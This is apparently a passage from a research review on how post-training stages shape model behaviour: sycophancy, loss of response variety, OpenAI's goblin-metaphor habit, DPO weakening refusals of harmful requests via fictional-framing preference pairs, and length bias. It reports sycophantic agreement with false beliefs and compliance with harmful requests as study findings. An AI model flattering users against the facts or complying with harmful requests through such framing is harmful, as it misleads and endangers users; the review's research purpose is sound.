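The researchers ran a controlled experiment on the reward, with a language model as the judge. Claude Opus wrote pairs of grading rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy. One rubric in each pair prioritised the value, and the other prioritised its opposite. The request to Claude did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO against each rubric separately.

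After 1,000 steps, the models trained to favour the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained to favour the opposite values. The difference had the same sign for all 20 values. It was 0.3 points at step 10 and grew throughout training. Since the starting model, prompts and algorithm were the same, the rubrics caused the difference and optimisation enlarged it. However, the researchers had picked these values because they were likely to have this effect, and 20 values chosen at random produced differences in both directions.

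### Sycophancy at each stage of open models

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) followed three open models through training with three tests of sycophancy. The first measures how often a model drops a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user argues against it. The second measures how often it sides with the user's opinion when choosing between two options. The third covers social sycophancy, such as validating a user who was in the wrong. Only the first test closely matches the definition of sycophancy as agreeing with a false belief. The table gives the scores as percentages.

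| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Dropped answers | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Dropped answers | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
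| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy comes mainly from pretraining and SFT, noting that the SFT checkpoints scored at least 92% as high as the models did after preference training. That ratio is slightly too high for the opinion test, where guessing would score 50%. Counting only the score above 50%, Tülu 3 after SFT had 83% of the sycophancy it had after preference training.

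SFT raised social sycophancy and agreement with opinions in every model, but it also made every model less likely to drop a correct answer. The largest single rise after SFT was 11.7 points, in Olmo 3's agreement with opinions. It came during reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a stage that involves no human preferences.

Small changes in the test can reverse whether base or post-trained models appear more sycophantic. Earlier work cited in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* found that base models seldom gave up a correct answer when challenged without an argument, and that this behaviour appeared after post-training. Yang and colleagues used increasingly forceful written rebuttals, the strongest of which invoked citations, and found the highest rates of sycophancy in the base models.

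Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) also studied Olmo 3 7B in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, but with multiple-choice questions and short challenges such as "That's wrong!" By their measure, the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO. Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 3.3 points at the same stage.

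Blank and colleagues then retrained the model on different preference pairs. In about half of Olmo 3's preference pairs, the preferred response comes from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model is 22.5 times as sycophantic on this test. DPO on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and DPO on the same pairs with the labels reversed produced 0.6%. SFT on the preferred responses from the full preference dataset raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did. KTO, IPO, SimPO and other methods that contrast good and bad responses raised it at least as much as DPO.

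The contrast between the teachers therefore mattered more than the preferred responses. Across 15 models trained on different pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the student's rate. Tülu 3's original DPO stage slightly reduced sycophancy, but when Blank and colleagues replaced its response pairs with pairs from the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled. DPO can thus raise or lower sycophancy in the same starting model, depending on which models wrote the responses.

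The pairs look harmless. Only 11 of Olmo 3's roughly 260,000 involve a user correcting a fact, and the update the user asks for is usually reasonable. Blank and colleagues used a probe of the model's activations to find the pairs most likely to be responsible for the sycophancy, but removing up to 60,000 of them had little effect. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that several refined probes and language models used as judges also failed to find the signal. A developer trying to avoid this kind of sycophancy would probably learn more from testing the two teachers than from reading the pairs they generated.

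## Loss of variety in responses

A finished chatbot often gives nearly the same answer each time it is asked a question, or tells the same story in slightly different words, whereas a base model's answers usually vary. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse, after the modes, or peaks, of a probability distribution. The blog post that popularised the term for language models described a model that had not been trained by reinforcement learning, although the post attributed the collapse to RLHF, as many people do.

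### The text-davinci-002 mistake

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a November 2022 post by the pseudonymous researcher janus, compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002 with davinci, an OpenAI base model. The post's title originally ended with "due to RLHF". When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 kept replying that there was no one answer, and often gave the next token a probability above 99%. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97.

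Janus also changed the middle of an answer and let text-davinci-002 continue from there. The new text fitted the change but usually returned to the same conclusion, sometimes word for word. Raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, did not help. The answers hardly changed at 1.4, and at 1.9 they turned into nonsense before they became varied.

Janus could not remember how OpenAI's use of RLHF had become an unquestioned assumption. The assumption seemed to explain the behaviour, since reinforcement learning is known to reduce randomness. Janus discussed it for months with dozens of people, none of whom objected, and may have mistaken the silence of better-informed people for confirmation. OpenAI had mentioned in a side note that it trained its public InstructGPT models with a method "similar but slightly different" from the one in its paper, but few people noticed.

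After learning of the mistake, janus changed the title and withdrew the claim about the training method, but kept the observations and still held that RLHF can cause mode collapse. In one example, an anecdote from Paul Christiano, OpenAI had accidentally overoptimised a policy for positive sentiment, and its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt.

Readers of *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus's separate correction, identified text-davinci-002's training method as FeedME, which is SFT on human demonstrations and on model samples that labellers rated 7 out of 7. One reader had asked OpenAI's Jan Leike which models wrote the samples, and he answered "a mix of previously trained models". If some of those models had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have learned its narrow answers by imitating them. The correction therefore showed that reinforcement learning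 on text-davinci-002 itself was not the cause, but it did not rule out an indirect effect from reinforcement learning on the earlier models.

A follow-up in March 2023 repeated some of the tests on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with PPO, and found that it did not favour 97. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model was not consistently less certain than the two post-trained models, and only text-davinci-002 collapsed on the prompts from the original post. The follow-up found no sign that RLHF narrows a model's answers more than SFT does. But it used few prompts and mostly measured the probabilities of a single token. A policy that ends every story at a wedding could pass such a test, because it might still have many options for each next word.

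### What researchers measure

Studies that disagree about the cause of mode collapse often measure different kinds of variety.

| Kind of variety | What researchers compare | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | The probabilities of the possible next tokens | Stories with different wording and the same plot |
| Within a prompt | Several responses to one prompt | Habits that recur whatever the prompt |
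| Across prompts | One response to each of many prompts | A fixed answer to each prompt |

The usual measure for the next token is entropy:

H = −Σ p(t) · log p(t)

The sum runs over all tokens t. Entropy is zero if the model is certain of the next token, and log k if k tokens are equally likely, so exp(H) can be read as the effective number of options. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) cites a related measure, the branching factor, which falls from about 12 in base models to about 1.2 in post-trained ones.

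The other two kinds of variety need a measure D of how much a set of responses differs:

- within-prompt variety = average over prompts of D(responses to that prompt)
- across-prompt variety = D(one response from each prompt)

D can measure how much the responses differ in wording, for example by counting distinct word sequences. It can also measure how much they differ in meaning, usually as 1 minus the average similarity of their embeddings, or in logic, by checking how often they contradict each other.

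A training stage can affect the variety of next-token predictions differently from the variety of whole responses. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that SFT and reward-based training have different effects on the two. In a chain of mathematics models, *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) found that SFT increased token-level variety and reinforcement learning reduced it, so SFT does not always make a model less varied.

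*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) looked for repetition across prompts in 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models. The prompts varied details such as the storyteller's gender, ethnicity and education. The newest model, gpt-3.5-turbo, kept reusing the same names and plots. An automatic topic analysis found no coherent topic in most of the stories from either text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, or an older model trained only with SFT. RLHF alone therefore doesn't explain the repetition in gpt-3.5-turbo, but the three commercial models differ in many other ways.

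### Fine-tuning, best-of-n and PPO compared

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran a more controlled comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They used SFT to train the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to summarise Reddit posts. They then used the same reward model both to pick the best of 16 samples from the SFT model and to train that model further with PPO at β = 0.05.

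GPT-4 judged the summaries from best-of-16 to be the best, followed by those from PPO and then SFT. The ranking was the same for Reddit posts and news articles, although the models had not been trained on news articles. Among a separate set of models trained to follow instructions, PPO did best, and its lead over SFT was clearest on unfamiliar instructions with several steps.

PPO also made the summaries less varied. The researchers sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. The PPO model's summaries of a given post differed much less in wording and meaning than the SFT model's, though not in logic. The gap was much smaller across posts. Best-of-16 was at least about as varied across posts as SFT on the measures of wording and meaning. It used the same reward model as PPO, so the reward model alone cannot explain PPO's loss of variety across posts. PPO may have optimised harder, as it typically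 moves the policy much further than best-of-n.

When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the KL penalty by raising β, within-prompt variety fell further, and quality fell too. Under the ideal formula, a stronger penalty should keep the policy closer to the SFT model and preserve its variety, so something about the real training runs must have reduced it.

Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences in variety between the instruction-following models. They suspected that their measures suit short texts better than long ones. Another possible reason is that the SFT model was trained on responses from text-davinci-003, so it may already have picked up some of that model's lack of variety. The online note *Generative AI mode collapse* describes how models that have never been through RLHF can become repetitive by imitating ChatGPT's output. Kirk and colleagues' comparison also starts from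 the SFT model, so it does not measure how much variety SFT had already removed from the base model.

### Labellers' liking for familiar text

People tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and argue that it would cause mode collapse even with a perfect reward model and optimiser. They write the reward as

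r(y) = u(y) + α · log π_ref(y)

Here u(y) is how good the response really is, and α is the strength of the bias. They use the base model as the reference model because a base model gives typical text a high probability. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp((u(y) + α log π_ref(y)) / β) = π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(u(y)/β)

The last factor is the same for equally good responses, so their relative probabilities depend only on their reference probabilities, which the bias raises to a power greater than 1. Suppose a reference model tells one joke about coffee twice as often as another, and both are equally funny. Without the bias, the ratio stays at 2 to 1. If α and β are both 0.1, the power is 2 and the ratio becomes 4 to 1. If α is still 0.1 but β is 0.02, the power is 6 and the ratio becomes 64 to 1.

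Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. The two responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. People still tended to rate the more probable response as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5 Base.

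These figures are better evidence that the bias exists than of how large it is. The researchers measured log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For a 100-token response, a bias of 0.57 per unit of per-token log-probability equals 0.0057 per unit of whole-response log-probability. At β = 0.1, that makes the power 1.06, whereas using 0.57 directly would make it 6.7. Equally correct responses can also differ in quality. Clear prose may be both more probable and more helpful, in which case part of the measured bias is a reasonable preference.

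If typicality bias is the main cause, the answer a model gives most often after training should be one that the base model already favoured. The evidence for this is mixed. Janus found that text-davinci-002's ranking of random numbers was mostly unrelated to the rankings of davinci and of code-davinci-002, which was probably its real base model. But *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* reports experiments in which a slight preference in a base model predicted which option would dominate after post-training, even in a different model family.

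### An objective with a narrow optimum

Mode collapse does not require biased labellers. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that the policy that maximises the usual objective is often narrow in itself. In the exponential formula for the best policy, a small gap between two scores becomes a large gap between probabilities. If the reference model writes two responses equally often and one scores 0.1 higher, the best policy prefers it by a factor of exp(0.1/β):

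| β | How much more often the best policy writes the higher-scoring response |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 times |
| 0.05 | 7.4 times |
| 0.01 | About 22,000 times |
| 0.001 | About 10⁴³ times |

A reward model will hardly ever give two equally good poems exactly the same score, so with a small β, successful training would leave the policy producing only one of them. GX-Chen and colleagues call 0.001 a commonly used value of β. At the 0.05 that Kirk and colleagues used, the same difference in scores has a fairly mild effect, so the strength of this argument depends on β and on the scale of the scores.

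*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the goal of maximising average reward. The KL penalty counteracts this loss rather than causing it. Without the penalty, the best policy would write only the highest-scoring response, or divide its probability among those tied for the top score.

When a program checks the answers, all correct ones usually get the same reward. The best policy then makes wrong answers less likely but keeps the correct ones in the same proportions as the reference model, at any β. If the correct answers become less varied, something other than the ideal formula must be the cause.

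One possible cause is a policy that cannot represent the ideal distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this by rewarding valid outputs from very simple policies, in which each token depends only on the one before it. At β = 0.02, 99.6% of the outputs were valid, but their entropy had fallen to 0.23, which is close to zero, the entropy of a policy with only one output. The same kind of policy could have come closer to the ideal distribution, but only by producing more invalid outputs.

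GX-Chen and colleagues also propose a remedy that changes only the rewards. They pick one good response z that the reference model writes often, and give every response y above a quality threshold the reward

R(z) + β · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

The extra term cancels the reference model's preference, so the best policy produces all the good responses equally often. In experiments on language models and on models that design molecules, this raised both variety and quality. These results show that changing the reward can preserve variety, but they do not show how much of the lack of variety in existing chatbots' responses comes from the objective.

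### Variety at each stage of training

Typicality bias and the reward objective can reduce variety only once preference training or reinforcement learning begins. SFT can reduce it earlier by training the model to imitate a narrow set of responses. Measurements at successive checkpoints show when the loss occurs.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) followed Zephyr, a chat model built from Mistral 7B with SFT and DPO, sampling ten answers to each of 200 questions and grouping them by shared words. Zhang and colleagues measured how much poems by Tülu 3 70B differed in meaning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks, with 16 responses per prompt. They studied the Think version, which reasons at length before answering, and the Instruct version, which answers directly. A dash in the table means the model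 had no further stage or the source gives no figure.

| Model | Measure | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | Groups among ten answers | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 | – |
| Tülu 3 70B | Differences in meaning between poems | 45.4% | 20.8% | 10.8% | – |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | Differences in meaning, base = 100% | 100% | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Differences in meaning, base = 100% | 100% | 62% | 39% | 34% |

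*The Alignment Tax* attributes Zephyr's loss of variety mainly to DPO, because the share of questions with all ten answers in one group rose from 1.5% after SFT to 4.0% after DPO. But that is a rise from only three questions to eight, and the average number of groups fell by about the same amount at each stage, so the evidence that DPO is the main cause is weak.

In Tülu 3, each stage roughly halved the variety of the poems. Labellers' preference for familiar text could explain the second halving. It could explain the first only if it reached the SFT data through other models such as GPT-4o, which wrote some of that data. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) also finds that answers to open-ended questions are already strikingly similar after SFT.

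Olmo 3 gives the best evidence that the choice of SFT data affects variety. The Think version learned from about 2.3 million examples written by only two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and kept 38% of the base model's variety. The Instruct version's SFT started from the Think SFT checkpoint and used data from a wider range of sources. Variety rose during this stage to 62% of the base model's level, so the figure in the Instruct row reflects a partial recovery.

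Karouzos and colleagues credit the mixture of sources for the recovery. But the Instruct data also left out the written reasoning, and training a narrow model on almost any new data might restore some variety. The researchers leave a direct test that changes only the data to future work. The result fits *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), which found that models can be less or more varied than the text they should match, depending on the model and dataset, and presents fine-tuning as a remedy for both.

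The effect of DPO on variety depended on the starting model. DPO reduced variety by 23 points in Instruct but by only 4 in Think, which had little variety left by then. Instruct's preference data also contained extra pairs, so the starting model may not explain the whole difference.

Olmo 3's developers also trained six versions with reinforcement learning directly on the base model, without SFT or DPO. These kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, so reinforcement learning doesn't always cause mode collapse, even without a KL penalty. But they solved only 50–61% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 93% for the finished Think model, so training may have changed them less. Their rewards also came mostly from checkable tasks, so these results are weak evidence about PPO with a model of human preferences. Rewards of this kind can still reduce variety. On GSM8K,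 the reinforcement learning stage lowered Instruct's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's.

Together, these measurements suggest that narrow SFT data caused the early loss and that preference training is unlikely to have caused all of it. They don't show that broader SFT data would make the finished model's responses more varied. Think and Instruct lost variety at different stages but ended at similar levels, and Karouzos and colleagues suspect that raising the final level would require changing the training objective.

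### Removed errors and hidden variety

Some variety is lost because the policy stops giving bad answers, which is an improvement. In the lightning example, a policy that stops writing the nonsense answer, C, becomes less varied but better. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct responses only, to separate this effect from real narrowing. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained. The figure was 57–64% on mathematics, and 38% and less than 10% on two programming tests.

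For stories, which have no correct answer, a language-model judge chose the finished models' work over the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the variety of meaning in Think's stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Their variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so counting only distinct phrases would have suggested that post-training made the stories more varied.

Repeated sampling is also less useful when a model's answers vary little. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, since Think's answers were nearly all the same. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, taking the most common answer lowered accuracy for every model because that answer was often the misconception, and more samples would only make such a mistake look more certain.

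Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without reasoning first, but this did not restore their variety. They conclude that the loss "cannot be addressed at inference time alone". However, Zhang and colleagues recovered some variety by asking models for five responses with a probability for each. This made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as it was with an ordinary request. The prompt raised the variety of poems by the DPO-trained Tülu 3 from 10.8% to about 30%, two thirds of the base model's level.

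Much of the base model's variety therefore survives post-training, but ordinary requests don't bring it out. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found a similar gap in a simpler task. Instruction-tuned models asked to choose among equally likely options gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. In some cases the favourite was over a million times as likely as an alternative, a difference too large for any available temperature setting to remove.

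## Verbal habits and single training examples

A verbal habit is easier to trace than a value or a tendency to flatter, because a text search can count how often a word appears. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such habit from users' complaints back to a reward. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

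### The goblin investigation

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked ChatGPT's responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of creatures asked the team to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The timing suggested that the new model was the source, but it didn't show which component of training caused the increase.

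The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that they clustered among users of "Nerdy", an optional personality in ChatGPT. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response as it did elsewhere. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. But the clustering did not yet show that training was responsible. Nerdy worked through a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that asked for playful language. People who choose a nerdy assistant may also talk more about fantasy games.

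OpenAI then examined the rewards by using Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the responses containing these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Since both responses answered the same task, users' interests cannot explain the difference. But the reward may have favoured a playful style that often accompanies the words, rather than the words themselves. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the same responses again would separate the two explanations. OpenAI does not report such a test, or how large the differences in score were.

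A third of the mentions still came from responses without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only to responses with it. OpenAI therefore tracked both kinds of response during training and found that mentions grew by nearly the same proportion in each. For example, if the rate with the prompt tripled from 1% to 3%, the rate without it might triple from 0.01% to 0.03%. The prompt cannot be the whole explanation, because the model had learned a habit that also appeared without it. OpenAI infers that the habit spread from the Nerdy training, but another reward that favoured creatures in both settings would produce the same pattern.

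OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", as well as too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The search showed one way the habit could pass from one model to the next, but not how much of it had passed that way.

OpenAI does not report testing any of these links by retraining. Repeating the reinforcement learning without the Nerdy reward would show whether the habit develops without it. Retraining on SFT data with the creature metaphors rewritten would show how much those examples contributed. Some press reports overstated the existing evidence. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* said that the personality "drove" 66.7% of all goblin mentions, but that figure describes where the mentions appeared and doesn't establish what caused them.

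### Why GPT-5.5 kept the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. GPT-5.5 never offered the personality, yet it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 had. Withdrawing a system prompt doesn't change a model's weights or the data used to train its successor, and GPT-5.5's training had started before OpenAI found the cause.

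OpenAI describes a feedback loop. A reward for playfulness makes the tic more common in the model's responses, some of those responses become SFT examples, and SFT makes the model still more likely to produce the tic. Removing the reward may not be enough, because a reward that neither favors nor penalizes goblins leaves the SFT model's habit in place. OpenAI doesn't say whether it also trained GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy reward, so the SFT data may not be the only reason the model kept the habit.

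OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but its account includes no measurements from a model trained after both changes. OpenAI also added an instruction to Codex's prompt for GPT-5.5.

That instruction was the best clue available to outsiders. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted it on 28 April, the day before OpenAI published its explanation, and Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* reported that it was in Codex's public code. It told the model not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant. Outsiders could also have counted creature words in successive models and compared ChatGPT's responses with the Nerdy personality switched on and off. None of this would have revealed the reward. Outsiders might even have wrongly ruled out the personality as the cause, because GPT-5.5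 mentioned goblins without ever having had it.

### Predicting what preference pairs will teach

OpenAI traced its goblins to a reward and a dataset. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, went one level finer and looked for the preference pairs that teach a behaviour, before running DPO on them. They mostly used Dolci, Olmo 3's preference dataset, and a Llama 3.1 8B model that they had fine-tuned on Olmo 3's SFT data. The main version of their method works as follows:

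1. Run the SFT model on both responses in each pair, and use a sparse autoencoder to break its activations down into about 65,000 features.
2. Combine features that tend to be active together into 814 concepts, such as religious discussion.
3. Sort the pairs into 512 groups according to the concepts found in either response, ignoring the labels.
4. For each group and concept, measure whether the concept is more common in the preferred or the rejected responses.
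5. Run DPO, and compare the model's responses before and after with the predictions.

The third step ignores the labels because groups based on them would already contain the pattern that the fourth step looks for. The fourth step calculates

Δ = (average of u inside the group) − (average of u outside the group)

Here u is the share of a concept's features that appear only in the preferred response, minus the share that appear only in the rejected one. Suppose the average u for refusal is −0.30 in a group of pairs about violent fiction and 0.02 in the rest of the data. Then Δ is −0.32, and the method predicts that DPO will weaken refusals on such subjects. Subtracting the average for the rest of the data removes differences found throughout the dataset, such as preferred responses being longer and so containing more of most concepts.

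The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation between concepts in the actual changes (R² = 0.9). A second version of the method starts from the prompts and identifies, for example, how preferred and rejected responses to physics questions differ. Its R² was lower, at 0.58. Bhalla and colleagues expected a weaker fit because many of these prompt groups contain only about 0.1% of the data, too little to change the model noticeably.

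The changes were measured on prompts from Dolci itself, so the figures do not show how well the method predicts behaviour on unfamiliar prompts. A good prediction also doesn't prove that particular pairs caused a change.

### Refusals traced to preference pairs

The method predicted that DPO on Dolci would affect refusals, and the trained model did refuse fewer harmful requests. Many of the preference pairs that seemed to cause this change presented harmful requests as fiction. In an example from Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the research, the prompt describes a fictional world without ethics and asks the model to play a rogue AI looking for a drug dealer. The preferred response plays along, while the rejected one refuses. After DPO, the model tried to help with a thriller scene about illegally modifying a gun, a request the SFT model had refused.

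DPO reduced refusals of harmful requests in all four models that Bhalla and colleagues tested, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters. The largest was trained on Tülu 3's preference data instead of Dolci. DPO also reduced refusals of harmless requests, so part of the change was an improvement. The drop in refusals of harmful requests is consistent with the fall in safety-related values that Sun and colleagues measured in Olmo 3.

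Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* tests the pairs more directly, using the older OLMo 2 7B. This model refused harmful requests after SFT. After DPO, it still refused the plain versions but often complied when the request included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The researchers ran both checkpoints' responses to 150 such prompts through the SFT model and averaged the differences in its activations. They then ranked 378,000 preference pairs by how closely the activation difference between the preferred and rejected responses matched this average, changed the data, and repeated DPO from the same SFT checkpoint.

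| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Delete the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Leave out the four worst of the 20 models that wrote the responses | 84% |

The deleted pairs made up about 8% of the data, and deleting them did not harm performance in mathematics or instruction following. Swapping the labels adds new training towards refusal, so the 63% is the better estimate of what the original pairs contributed. The labels clearly mattered, so likelihood displacement is probably not the whole explanation. Which models had written the pairs also mattered, as with sycophancy.

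Someone with access only to the finished model could have shown that it complied with harmful requests, and that fictional settings or word limits made this more likely. They could not have known that the SFT version refused, so they might have blamed the base model or a lack of safety data. Ai2 (2026) says the tracing was possible because it had released the pairs, intermediate checkpoints and training recipes. Leon Bergen, one of the researchers, says his team could change one part of the pipeline and compare the result with the official checkpoints. Goodfire has also put a viewer online where anyone can browse the groups of pairs.

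### Planted traits and repairs

Bhalla and colleagues also planted traits in the training data to see whether they could stop a model from learning them. The traits were goblin metaphors, cheerfulness, avoiding conflict, formality and overconfidence. For each trait, they rewrote the SFT responses to about 5% of the prompts to show it, and made new preference pairs for about 5% of the DPO prompts, with the trait only in the preferred response. The model trained on the goblin data mentioned goblins in about half of its responses to Ai2's standard tests of ability.

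At the normal settings, including a trait only in the preference pairs did not instill it, because the SFT model hardly ever showed it. A lower β and a higher learning rate could overcome this, but they damaged the model's general abilities. The traits therefore depended on both SFT and preference training, and OpenAI suspects the same of its models' references to goblins.

The researchers tried four kinds of repair during DPO. Filtering removes the examples or words that carry the trait. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction that asks for the trait during training and leaves it out afterwards, so that the model can associate the trait with the instruction. Activation steering pushes the network's activations towards the trait during training, which leaves the weights less to learn. Reward shaping changes the loss itself:

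loss = −average of log σ(h + λ · (s(y_w) − s(y_l)))

Here h is the gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, s measures how strongly a response shows the trait, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose fitting a pair's label well requires a total of 2 inside the brackets. If the trait term already supplies 1.5, the policy has to learn a gap of only 0.5.

| Repair | Planted traits | Refusals | Formatting |
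|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Less reliable for broad traits | Less consistent | Among the best when it removed single words or symbols |
| Inoculation prompting | Mostly effective | No consistent gain | Weaker |
| Activation steering | Mostly effective | Poor at first, better after a change | Weaker |
| Reward shaping | Mostly effective | Most consistent | Among the best |

Reward shaping did well on refusals partly because a larger λ can strengthen a behaviour beyond what the model would learn from the data, while filtering can only stop the model from learning something. Steering towards refusal on the preferred responses worked poorly, perhaps because those responses often complied and the model learned to counteract the steering. Steering on the rejected responses, which often refused, worked better.

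The planted traits were an easy test in one respect. The researchers knew what they were looking for and had built a detector for each trait from examples written for the purpose. The repairs were less successful with four narrow behaviours that the method had found in Dolci:

- flattering users who ask pseudo-profound physics questions
- inventing web links in answers on sensitive subjects
- recognising which benchmark a question comes from
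- writing fan fiction about characters whose flatulence kills the fish in a pond

The best repair for each behaviour reduced it on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. After the researchers used a text search to find and remove matching preference pairs, DPO still increased the model's willingness to write the fan fiction. They then found a much larger group of such examples in the SFT data. Other preference pairs may have strengthened what SFT had already taught, in which case cleaning the preference data alone would not have been enough.

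### Habits that survive filtering

Some habits don't seem to depend on any small set of examples. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a model in a scaled-down imitation of Olmo 3's SFT, using about 25,000 examples and training only a small set of added weights. They used language-model judges, activations and influence functions to score every example for its likely effect on seven behaviours. Except for refusals, deleting the highest-scoring 10% of examples generally changed a behaviour no more than deleting a random 10%.

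Deleting the 10% of training examples judged most responsible did not stop the model from telling users that their feelings were valid, even though only about 0.2% of the examples combined words such as "feelings" or "concern" with "valid". Removing every bold marker from the training data did not change the share of answers with bold text. Rewriting the examples also failed, unlike in Google DeepMind's experiments on Gemini.

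Scoring did work in one test. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice into ordinary data, and a language-model judge found 97% of them. Deleting the examples it ranked highest cut the resulting misbehaviour from 18.7% to zero. Training on coding problems alone produced most of the seven behaviours, though not refusals. Rosser and Lee therefore suspect that Olmo 3 had already learned an assistant persona late in pretraining, and that almost any SFT data brings it out. They tested this only on their small-scale version of SFT, and full SFT may teach more.

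This makes the outcome of OpenAI's filtering hard to predict. A word that a recent reward has amplified may be easier to remove than bold text, but the only way to find out whether the word is gone is to test a model retrained on the filtered data.

### Length and formatting

Long answers are an older example, and researchers have studied them by changing several components separately. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on three preference datasets. WebGPT has human judgements of answers to general questions, Stack uses votes on technical answers, and RLCD has synthetic pairs from prompts designed to produce a better and a worse response.

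| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over SFT, ordinary reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over SFT, reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |

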